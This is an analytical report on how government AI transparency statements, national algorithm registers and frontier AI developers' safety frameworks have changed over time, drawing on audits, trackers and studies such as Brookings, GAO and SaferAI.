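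Others met every requirement of the standard but revealed little. The Australian Federal Police wrote of "exploring opportunities to enrich data". The auditors point out that this could mean cleaning up a sound recording or predicting who will commit a crime. The most useful statements described specific uses of AI. IP Australia, which registers trade marks, explained that the public can use a fully automated tool to check a proposed mark.

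Readers can reasonably disagree about the Australian Taxation Office's statement. Mallesons named it one of the best, partly because it describes how AI prompts taxpayers to double-check unusual entries. Information Age criticised its descriptions as broad, given that the office was running or developing 43 AI models. Agencies don't have to list individual systems, so a statement can be better than most and still leave an overseer unable to examine any particular model.

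### Automated decisions that do not count as AI

The tax office also says it does not consider "rules-based analytics" to be AI, because such software does not infer how to produce its results. Pan and colleagues found this exclusion throughout the statements they collected. The repetition isn't harmful boilerplate, because the agencies are applying the same international definition of AI, and a reader who sees the exclusion at least knows what the statement leaves out.

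But the exclusion can cover systems with serious effects. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used automated income averaging to demand repayments from people on welfare, a method that a royal commission found unlawful. A simple averaging formula would probably not count as AI. Pan and colleagues also warn that a model trained on data could escape disclosure if its programmers converted it into fixed rules, even though the rules would keep any faults the model had learned.

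The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) examined this gap in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026. The Act requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they follow when making decisions. The OAIC looked at the websites of 23 agencies whose legislation allows a computer to make decisions, and only four disclosed that they used this power. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions.

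Some of the 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency can have the power to automate decisions without using it. But at least one, a regulator, did have something to disclose. It said in its AI statement that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight, but the OAIC learned from other documents that it calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been true, but it left out the automation that readers would encounter. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require agencies to describe some automated decisions in their privacy policies.

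### Assurances, shared systems and Copilot

Agencies that deal with vulnerable people often describe what they do not do with AI. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, writes, "We do not use AI to process claims". This statement is negative but specific, because an auditor could disprove it by finding a single claim that AI had processed.

Treasury's assurance is much weaker. Treasury wrote that it "does not use AI in ways that the public may directly interact with" or that significantly affect them "without human intervention". This could mean that the public never encounters Treasury's AI, that any effects are minor, or that the effects are significant but an official is involved. *AI transparency in practice* found the same wording, sometimes paraphrased, in 19 of the 110 statements, and attributed it to the original standard, which combined several questions in one. Here the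 similar wording is boilerplate, because agencies with different practices could all use it truthfully.

Small agencies often refer readers to a larger one. The parliamentary budget office and the departments that serve the two houses of parliament all say that the Department of Parliamentary Services provides their technology. This is accurate and avoids repetition. Pan and colleagues see a weakness in this approach because readers need one statement to learn about the shared system and another to learn how the small agency uses it. The same writing assistant poses different risks in an office that estimates the cost of election promises than in one that schedules committee meetings.

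The descriptions of Microsoft 365 Copilot are the most alike. In its statement, reproduced on the APS AI Tracker's *Digital Transformation Agency* page, the agency says Copilot helps automate repetitive tasks, summarise documents, write emails and reports, and analyse data. Austrade, the government's trade promotion agency, gives the same list in nearly the same words. Both accounts are probably true, but they describe the product rather than the agency, so any organisation with a Copilot licence could print them unchanged. An overseer would learn more from knowing whether staff may use Copilot to summarise a confidential briefing or draft a letter refusing someone a grant.

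### What changed between versions

No published study follows the statements across years. The APS AI Tracker archives them, and its maintainers know of no other project that tracks the changes (*About this tracker*). Its record begins nine months after the first deadline, and the maintainers call this late start its biggest limitation (*Reading the data*). By 12 June 2026 they had logged 436 changes, some of them caused by website redesigns or copying errors.

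The word-by-word comparisons in the APS AI Tracker's *Timeline* include four agencies that heavily rewrote their statements. Their changes show what kinds of edits agencies make, but the four agencies are not a random sample.

| Agency | What became more specific | What disappeared or became vaguer |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Communications and Media Authority | Lists tasks for which staff now use generative AI | The job title of its accountable official, and a rule against using generative AI tools without specific approval |
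| Austrade | Reports that all staff now have Copilot, and that AI helps to monitor social media | Machine-learning models that look for new export markets |
| Australian Law Reform Commission | Names three products on trial and the research tasks staff may give them | A requirement that staff acknowledge internal guidance before using AI tools |
| Australian Office of Financial Management | Answers separately on decisions, service delivery and contact with the public | No clear loss, but much of the new text on managing risk is general |

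On balance, these statements became more informative. The communications regulator had written that it "may employ AI", using the same sentence that the auditors criticised in the eSafety Commissioner's statement. It now writes that it is "currently using" generative AI to transcribe meetings, edit documents and find patterns in data. An overseer would worry about a change in the other direction, from "will" to "may". The regulator also promises not to make final regulatory or enforcement decisions without accountable human judgement.

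Still, two of the deletions removed things an overseer might have checked. The regulator replaced its clear commitment to ban unapproved tools with a softer description of how it assesses tools before approving them. Austrade was right to remove the export models from its statement if it stopped using them, but if it still uses them, the statement has become less complete even though it is longer. An outsider can't tell which is true.

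Austrade's rewrite also shows that a statement can become more specific and more like other statements at the same time. The rewrite added new facts, but it also added a commitment to "demonstrating, encouraging and supporting the safe and responsible adoption of AI" across the public service. That sentence came word for word from the Digital Transformation Agency, and it suits that agency, whose job is to promote AI across the government, much better than it suits Austrade, which helps exporters.

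Such borrowing seems to be common. The APS AI Tracker has identified 175 groups of shared passages. In 81 of them, one agency added the passage after the archive began and others followed. In another 53, one agency already had the passage by then and others added it later. The maintainers do not claim to know who copied whom, since agencies may have drawn on the new policy or an unpublished draft. Shared text is also not always a sign of borrowing. The archive rates the health department's statement as 0% original, but it also tracks the department under a former name, so it may be comparing the department's text with itself.

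Some agencies have let their statements go out of date. The APS AI Tracker's June 2026 copy of the Inspector-General of Taxation's statement was still dated 19 February 2025, although its yearly review had been due several months earlier. The Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote the standard, updated its own statement only in part. The statement now names the manager of the AI branch instead of the chief technology officer as one of two accountable officials, but it still lists duties for "the CTO".

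The same statement still says that the public does not interact with the agency's AI, or feel significant effects from it, "without a human intermediary or intervention". That phrase comes from the standard as it stood in March 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. The current version has replaced it with two separate questions. The agency's statement has improved in other respects. Mallesons found no individual uses of AI in it in 2025, but it now discloses that AI assesses applications and makes recommendations to a human decision-maker.

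The improvements and losses cannot be separated from the effects of the new policy. Several agencies rewrote their statements after December 2025, when the questions changed, and many had also moved from testing AI to using it. Reviews in 2027 will be a better test of drift if the standard stays the same.

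## Do algorithm registers stay complete and current?

An Australian agency describes all its uses of AI in one short prose statement. An algorithm register has a separate entry for each system, with fixed fields, and Dutch and British entries also carry a date. Omissions are easy to see because they leave blank fields, and a researcher can count the blanks in a thousand entries with a short program. But a register needs more upkeep than a statement. Any new model, supplier or threshold can put an entry out of date, and an agency with 300 systems has 300 entries to maintain.

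### A Dutch entry, field by field

The Hague registered Q-Bot, a tool that looks for probable errors in the city's property data. The table uses the machine-translated English version of the entry, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Algorithm data quality* (2024).

| Field | What The Hague entered | What an overseer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Last change | 23 August 2024 | See how long the entry has stood unedited |
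| Publication category | "Other algorithms", below "high-risk" and "impactful" | Challenge the category if the tool affects people |
| Impact assessment | **Blank** | Ask whether the city did one |
| Status | Out of use | Ask when and why the city stopped |
| Theme | Organisation and business operations | Very little |
| Begin date | **Blank** | Nothing |
| Contact | An office email address | Send questions |
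| Link | None, because the code is proprietary | Ask why the city can't publish a tool it built itself |
| Goal and impact | Finds patterns that suggest errors, but does not correct them | Check that no correction happened automatically |
| Considerations | Helps specialists find errors in a targeted way | Nothing, since this fits any data-checking tool |
| Human intervention | "Yes, this is the core of the application." | Very little, without knowing who reviews what |
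| Risk management | Limited risk, with no personal data | Test the claim against the source files |
| Data | Leasehold contracts, properties and land registry plots | Request those files |
| Technical design | Combines existing machine-learning methods and marks values as normal or irregular | Work out roughly how it runs, but not how often it is wrong |

The plainest answers in the Q-Bot entry are the most useful. Its data field lists leasehold contracts, which normally name the leaseholder, so an auditor who reads it has good reason to ask how the city kept personal data out. The answer on human intervention is so general that it could appear in almost any entry. The entry also gives no start or end date, so readers can't tell from it how long Q-Bot ran.

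These gaps matter little for a retired tool that checked property records, but more for an entry on parking in Amsterdam that the Dutch Algorithm Register listed in June 2025 as impactful and in use. The impact assessment field in that entry was also blank.

### Four national systems

The American inventory has the strongest legal basis of the four. The Advancing American AI Act requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides what the entries contain. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 general fields, though not all apply to every system. It adds nine fields on safeguards for deployed systems that the agency judges to be *high-impact*, meaning that their output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies may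 not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory.

The Dutch register still has no statutory basis. In September 2025, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) told parliament that it did not yet consider a legal duty appropriate and preferred to develop standards that auditors could check. Ministries had agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch government (2025).

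Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes Britain's template as having two tiers, one in plain language for the public and one with detail for experts. The online collection, *Algorithmic transparency records*, labels each record with its publication date and the version of the standard, so readers can tell whether a missing answer was required.

Since 2020, a Treasury Board directive in Canada has required federal departments to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. Departments must update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. In November 2025 the government also launched a broader AI register, which lists each system's purpose, status and developer.

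The Dutch counts below come from the national government and its Ministry of the Interior. The British counts come from OECD OPSI, which covers public sector innovation, and from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The US counts come from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

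| Country | Legal force | Entries over time |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Government policy and agreements | 675 (January 2025), 1,034 (July 2025), 1,450 (June 2026) |
| United Kingdom | Binding policy for central government | 6 (after the 2022 pilots), 125 (spring 2026) |
| United States | Statute | 710 (2023), 2,133 (2024), 3,611 (2025) |
| Canada | Binding policy for the impact assessments | About 400 in the first edition of the AI register (November 2025) |

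The countries count different things. A Dutch entry can be a simple set of rules used by a village council, while Britain requires entries only for tools that affect or deal with the public. The American growth rate also depends on the baseline. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% in 2025 because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings reports 69%.

### Blank, wrong and copied answers

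*Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (Janssen, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, is the earliest measurement of the Dutch register's quality. It found that 54.86% of all fields were empty. The city of Utrecht had left 83% of its fields empty and Amsterdam 61%. The field on a human rights impact assessment was empty in 89% of entries. The thesis gives the register's size as about 160 entries, but its percentages fit a total of 117, so Janssen probably analysed a smaller or older copy.

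Some of those blanks were legitimate. The supplier field was empty in 98% of entries, and a city that builds its own tool has no supplier to name. But readers can't tell whether a blank means "not applicable" or "not answered". Blanks also explain most of the thesis's low figures on correctness. Only 8.55% of web-address fields passed Janssen's check, but 88.89% were empty, so about three quarters of the addresses that officials did enter were valid.

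Completed fields can still be wrong. In one entry, an official answered "false" to whether the algorithm used the national population register, then explained in the next field that it did. The team running the register checked every submission, but Janssen points out that outsiders can hardly verify, for example, that a human reviews every result.

Anyone could repeat Janssen's count to look for drift, because the website lets visitors download all the entries. Official interest in the entries' quality has grown since that count. *Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister*, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's study of the register's users, puts reducing the number of empty and badly completed fields first in its list of improvements. The ministry has also asked the government's internal auditor to test the quality and completeness of the entries, and the Dutch government (2025) scheduled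 the audit for the second quarter of 2026.

American entries have similar gaps in a more sensitive area, safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact systems in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required safeguard information. That figure includes entries missing only one answer, so it doesn't mean that most were nearly empty. Agencies also had to publish the inventories about two months before the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting the safeguards in place, though the systems were already in use.

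The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has found information missing from simpler fields. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that over a quarter of the inventory entries omitted the system's expected benefit to the agency. An earlier GAO audit of 23 agencies recommended that 15 of them update their inventories to include required information.

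Copied text seems to be a smaller problem in registers than in statements. Two entries saved ten minutes apart in the Dutch Algorithm Register in December 2025 use the same sentence to describe the technique. Since both tools automate routine office work with the same kind of software, the repetition is probably accurate. Inconsistent duplicates are more worrying. Brookings found agencies that had listed the same tool several times for different offices and given it different risk classifications.

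### Systems that never appear

A growing register shows that officials are adding entries, but finding out how many systems are still missing requires an independent count. The Dutch audit office did one in 2024, when it asked 70 government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). Of these, 5%, or about 22 systems, were in the register. Not every omission was a breach, because 167 systems were still experiments and the register does not have to include all AI. But DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the audit office's spokesman, Ewout Irrgang, told a broadcaster of "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because riskier systems would have to meet strict European rules.

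Letters from ministries also show gaps. In July 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2025) reported that it and the asylum ministry had published three high-risk systems and had seven left to publish. The Dutch Ministry of Finance planned to register the algorithms of the tax and customs services in 2025, but those of the service that pays childcare benefits only in 2026. The government had created the register after a scandal over those benefits, in which algorithms helped to pick out parents whom officials then wrongly accused of fraud.

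The year-end deadline clearly sped up publication. By the Dutch government's monthly counts, the register grew by 81 entries in December 2025, the most in any month of the year to June 2026. In May 2026 it grew by 20. Some of that slowdown may be because ministries had finished publishing their entries, but large parts of Dutch government had barely begun. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had published anything by June, and Maastricht and Zwolle had joined the register without publishing an entry. Just over half of all entries were in the lowest category, and 41 were high-risk systems.

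A target can also be easy to meet. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs wanted each of its organisations to publish all high-risk systems by the end of 2025, but only "at least one" impactful algorithm. British departments met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, that commitment left out the public bodies attached to departments. It also did not cover tools that departments had overlooked, or whether published records stayed accurate.

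GAO found that the tools missing from the IRS inventory included several that officials said the agency had bought to help build criminal cases. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one. It posted its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). Brookings notes that the inventories also don't cover AI brought into agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

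### How a register decays

A register entry can become out of date without anyone editing it, whereas a sentence in a transparency statement becomes vaguer when someone rewrites it. Suppose the invented benefits agency's entry still lists the share of claims its model flags as 4% when the actual share is 12%. That is an error in one entry, but if the share of out-of-date entries rises every year, the register as a whole has drifted, because an overseer can rely on less of it even though its wording is no vaguer.

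The date of the last change is an imperfect guide to whether an entry is out of date, because it shows when someone last edited the entry, not when someone last checked it. Q-Bot's entry could go unedited for years and stay accurate, because the tool is no longer in use. The same date on the entry for a live system that selects people for inspection would be a reason to check whether the entry is still accurate.

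Entries can also disappear. An American agency must list a retired system as retired in the next inventory, but can leave it out after that. Somebody who learns in 2028 that an algorithm scored them in 2024 may not find it in the current inventory. The Hague kept Q-Bot's entry online and changed its status, which preserves the record but makes the city appear to use more algorithms than it does.

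The most important form of decay is reclassification. OMB requires the nine safeguard fields only for systems that are both deployed and high-impact. If an official changes "high-impact" to "not high-impact", or "deployed" to "pilot", the agency no longer has to fill in any of them. A measure of vague language would miss this, because the official has changed one multiple-choice answer and deleted other answers.

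The high-impact test leaves room for such choices. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to report safeguards for AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is "the principal basis" for one. Officials often combine a model's output with their own judgement, so they can argue that many influential systems don't meet the narrower test. Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) read the test differently in the 2025 inventory. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) marked systems as not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection marked similar systems as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action.

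### What changed between American inventories

The American inventories are the best available test of drift in a register because researchers can compare several yearly editions from the same agencies. However, the total number of entries is a poor guide. NASA's entries rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025, accounting for more than a quarter of the government-wide growth. A spokeswoman attributed the jump to fuller reporting, especially of research projects, rather than a big change in how much AI the agency used, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Other changes pushed the totals down. OMB let agencies move 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and writing code, to a separate list, so an entry could leave the main inventory while staff kept using the tool.

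Following individual entries avoids some of these problems. Brookings matched more than 1,000 systems between the 2024 and 2025 inventories using the names agencies gave them, because the combined government file for 2024 had no identification numbers. OMB forbids agencies to reuse a number, which should make systems easy to trace, but it lets them remove the numbers from the version they publish.

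| Systems in both inventories | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as risky in 2024 and still high-impact in 2025 | 175 |
| Flagged in 2024 but downgraded in 2025 | 32 |
| Not flagged in 2024 but high-impact in 2025 | 8 |

Downgrades outnumbered upgrades by four to one. They included nine law enforcement systems at the Justice Department, among them tools that sort incoming threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. Most of this change therefore reflects the new definition, and agencies did not necessarily become less candid. The result for an overseer is the same, because agencies no longer have to describe the safeguards for the downgraded systems.

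The entries that Brookings could not match may matter more. Of the 351 systems that agencies flagged as risky in 2024, 207 appear in the comparison and the other 144, or 41%, had no entry under the same name in 2025. Agencies may have renamed some and removed others that no longer met the criteria for inclusion. Retirement should not explain the gap, because agencies must still list a system once more if they retired it during the year. Without identification numbers, outsiders can't tell how many of the 144 are still in use.

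The entries that remained also lost detail. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had explained in 2024 how it protected veterans from harmful uses, but gave less detail in its 2025 release. She acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care without publishing it.

That loss was partly temporary. OMB had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that lacked the minimum safeguards by 3 April 2026, and to update their inventories. Veterans Affairs then filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. But seven of the nine fields are multiple choice, so the new answers may not replace the explanations that Friedler found missing.

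Other agencies met the deadline by changing the status of their systems so that it no longer applied to them. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact systems, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Veterans Affairs moved four systems back to the development stage or retired them. Five large departments, including Justice and Health and Human Services, had posted no update when FedScoop checked.

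### Homeland Security's second draft

DHS published its updated inventory in July, three months late. It generally completed the safeguard fields for its high-impact systems, so the update was more informative overall than January's inventory. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) shows that some entries lost information.

| System | January 2026 | July 2026 |
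|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | High-impact, with safeguards described | Downgraded without a reason, safeguard answers erased |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | Deployed, with every safeguard "in-progress" | Moved back to a pilot without a reason, safeguard answers erased |
| AskTSA, which sorts travellers' questions | Deployed | Deleted without a reason |
| Answer Engine, an airport screening tool | Not high-impact | High-impact, with safeguards described |
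| Real-Time Language Translation Services | Not yet deployed | Deployed since June 2025, with supplier, risks and safeguards described |
| Hurricane Score, which rates the chance that a migrant will abscond | High-impact | Retired |

The translation tool's new entry is the most detailed of the six, and it shows that the old one was false. ICE had been using the tool in immigration interviews for about seven months when the January inventory listed it as still in development. A researcher who scored only the text would record an improvement in July and miss the January error. The department made the same kind of error with a Coast Guard tool that detects people in the water, which it listed as a pilot in January although the tool had been in operation since September 2024.

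ICE may have retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019, because the deadline required agencies to drop high-impact systems that lacked safeguards. In that case, the rule worked as intended. The licence plate reader's return to pilot status is harder to interpret. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards only if they are limited in scale and duration, among other conditions, and this system had been operational since September 2025. The new label is accurate if ICE cut back its use of the reader, but otherwise the agency has removed a live system from scrutiny.

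A written reason would help an overseer tell these cases apart. DHS gave one when it downgraded a database of visa applicants that uses facial recognition. It said that the tool works as an advanced search function and that officers do not use its output as a principal basis for any decision. An auditor could test that explanation by checking how often officers refuse a visa after the tool reports a match.

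## How have frontier safety frameworks changed?

A frontier safety framework mostly describes what a developer will do about models it hasn't built yet, whereas a register entry describes a system an agency already has. The framework's useful content is therefore the developer's promises about which test results would make it add safeguards or stop work, and who would decide. Several developers have replaced their frameworks at least once, and comparing the versions shows which promises lasted.

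### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI released a "Beta" version of its Preparedness Framework in December. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which set capability thresholds. By December 2025, three of the twelve policies lacked them. All three came from newcomers, so the share of policies with thresholds fell because the group had grown.

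Some companies promised a framework but have not published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identifies six that made the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Neither Mistral nor Zhipu had one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies that lists Zhipu under its new name, Z.ai.

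The twelve existing frameworks share an outline. All describe some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Developers have also settled on similar dangers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Their thresholds are similar too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 all ask, in different words, whether a model would give someone with limited scientific training serious help with a weapon.

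Some of this likeness may have a common source, since METR also writes example frameworks to illustrate what a developer might publish.

### The same headings, different contents

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, went beyond the outline and graded what each framework commits its company to do. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if its answer is exemplary. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the criteria on governance, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores. They graded only the frameworks, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly.

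In the March 2026 version of the study, scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard, comparing a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. A company that copied the best answer any of the twelve companies had given on each criterion would score 51%.

That figure is so far above every real score because the frameworks have different strengths. Suppose one company scores 90% and 10% on two questions, and another scores 10% and 90%. Both average 50%, but a company that copied the better answer to each question would average 90%. Among the real frameworks, Cohere's came last but has the clearest method of ranking risks by likelihood and severity. G42 has the only well-defined management committee for AI risk, while OpenAI and Naver have the strongest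 board oversight. Anthropic has the only clear executive risk officer and does the most to protect staff who report breaches.

The next table sets METR's count of each shared element beside the grades that Stelling and colleagues gave for its content.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Best content | Weaker content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 11 of 12 | Amazon, 74%: almost three pages, with named encryption standards | xAI, 0%: "appropriate information security standards" |
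| Safeguards on deployment | 12 of 12 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 40% | The other nine, 10–30% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, 50% | The other eight, 25% or less |
| Frequency of evaluations | 9 of 12 | Anthropic, 100%: fixed intervals and increases in computing power | Seven companies, 10% or less |
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | Anthropic, 49% across all governance criteria | Cohere, 7% |

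The two studies define some elements slightly differently. For example, METR does not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development, while Stelling and colleagues give xAI half marks on a criterion that also covers deployment. Still, the table shows why counting shared headings is a poor way to measure convergence in substance. xAI and Amazon both have a passage on security, but only Amazon's would help an auditor decide what to inspect.

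The gap between 18% and 51% somewhat exaggerates how easily companies could improve. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores where the graders happened to be generous. Also, 24 of the 65 highest scores came from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in AI capability. Those companies may find it easier to promise strict measures because they are less likely to need them soon. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, received several of the highest scores.

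The gap also varies by subject. A framework combining the best answers would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so a developer that leaves them out has chosen not to adopt an established practice. On risk analysis and evaluation, even the combined best answers would score only 28%. No framework states how likely a severe harm must be for the company to consider the risk unacceptable. This seems to reflect a lack of methods as well as a lack of candour, because nobody has yet found a reliable way to estimate such probabilities.

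### What two companies took out

These scores describe frameworks at one date, but xAI and Google DeepMind replaced theirs during the assessment. Stelling and colleagues therefore applied the same criteria to the old and new versions and recorded the following changes.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| **xAI** | **February 2025** | **August 2025** |
| Outside testing | Commits to having external experts attack its safeguards to find weaknesses | No such commitment, but xAI "may also provide" outside experts with unredacted publications |
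| Choice of verb | "would" | "may" throughout |
| Telling law enforcement | Commits to notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| **Google DeepMind** | **Version 2.0** | **Version 3.0** |
| Dangerous speed-up of AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Dangerous cyber capability | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
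| Monitoring after release | Lists sources such as misuse incidents, continued testing and updated threat models | "post-market monitoring" |
| Safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| Who oversees decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
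| Comparison with rivals | No provision | Lets the company weigh the extra risk relative to competitors |

Most of these edits match the definition of drift toward boilerplate. DeepMind replaced named councils, which an overseer could have asked for minutes, with "appropriate governance function", a phrase any developer could use unchanged. The new threshold for AI research omits the old one's rate and baseline period, so a reader can't tell whether research at twice the earlier pace would count.

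The xAI evidence is weaker because Stelling and colleagues say in a footnote that the February text was a draft. A company may reasonably promise less in a final policy than in a draft, and the August text is the first that anyone could hold xAI to. The timing is still awkward, because the draft contained specific capability thresholds that xAI later removed, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for cyber capabilities. xAI still uses some numbers, defining an unacceptable misuse as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. METR's December comparison also calls xAI's policy heavily quantitative, but METR (2025) had used the same sentence in March, when only the draft existed.

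Every change that Stelling and colleagues list for the two companies lowered a score. They don't count the commitments that each company kept or strengthened, so their tables can't be used to calculate what share of commitments weakened. They also chose these two companies because of when the companies published, which makes the pair a poor sample of the industry. Weaker text also doesn't prove weaker practice, since DeepMind's councils could be meeting as often as before.

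Fear of liability could explain the removal of figures and promises, but it hardly explains the removal of the councils' names. DeepMind may have wanted wording that would stay accurate after a reorganisation.

### What developers added

DeepMind's third version also adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with both additions, and with covering models that it uses only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, no other framework covers as many of the main types of risk. But DeepMind calls its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory" and sets no level of misalignment risk that it would refuse to accept. Its framework therefore became both broader and less precise, as many privacy policies did after the GDPR.

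Meta's framework seems to have grown too. In December 2025, METR found that it covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were crediting Meta with provisions on loss of control and more detail on how it identifies risks. They also complained that Meta does not disclose its thresholds and narrows what counts as a risk within the framework's scope.

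OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, is the best-documented mix of gains and losses. According to OpenAI, the first version had set up a team to forecast risks and report regularly to a Safety Advisory Group. It also admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a dedicated effort to find new types. Stelling and colleagues found no such effort in the second version. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI moved some other risks out of the framework and into its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns.

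OpenAI also described its safeguards more fully. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as reducing a risk enough. It sets separate aims for resisting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, detecting misuse and restricting access to trusted users. Staff must also compile a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75% for describing what its safeguards against misuse must achieve, the highest mark of the twelve they assessed. The framework also defines dangerous self-improvement numerically, as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

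*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early analysis by the AI Lab Watch project, was also mixed. It found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the prominent discussion of misaligned models inside the company, which the first version had covered in a single frustrating sentence. But it judged that the document was not "much of a commitment", because the passages on safeguards did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked. A framework can therefore add relevant detail and still let the company decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

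### Promises to pause

The most valuable promise in a framework is probably the promise to stop, because the company would give up the most by keeping it. Anthropic's May 2025 policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

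Unlike xAI and DeepMind, Anthropic published long explanations of why it thought the change was right. The explanations don't restore the promise, but they let readers dispute the reasons and learn of the loss without comparing two documents. The change is also a poor example of drift toward boilerplate, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of those they read, with definitions, thresholds and tiers of risk. An overseer who measured only specificity would not notice when a commitment is weakened in specific language.

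The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

The evidence on DeepMind conflicts. The reviewers say it effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, but METR counted version 3.0 of its framework among the policies with conditions for halting both development and deployment. METR recorded only whether such conditions were present, so the reviewers may have read the same passages and found them too loose to bind the company.

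The index is more useful for comparing companies than for measuring change. Seven experts assessed nine companies, though not every expert graded every subject. The average grades for safety frameworks were as follows:

| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (no framework) | D- |
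| DeepSeek and Mistral (no framework) | F |

The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Neither new indicator concerns frameworks, so the basis for these grades did not change. The additions could still move a company's overall grade even if its framework stayed the same, and the institute's main table shows trends only for overall grades. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, and a new member had joined the panel.

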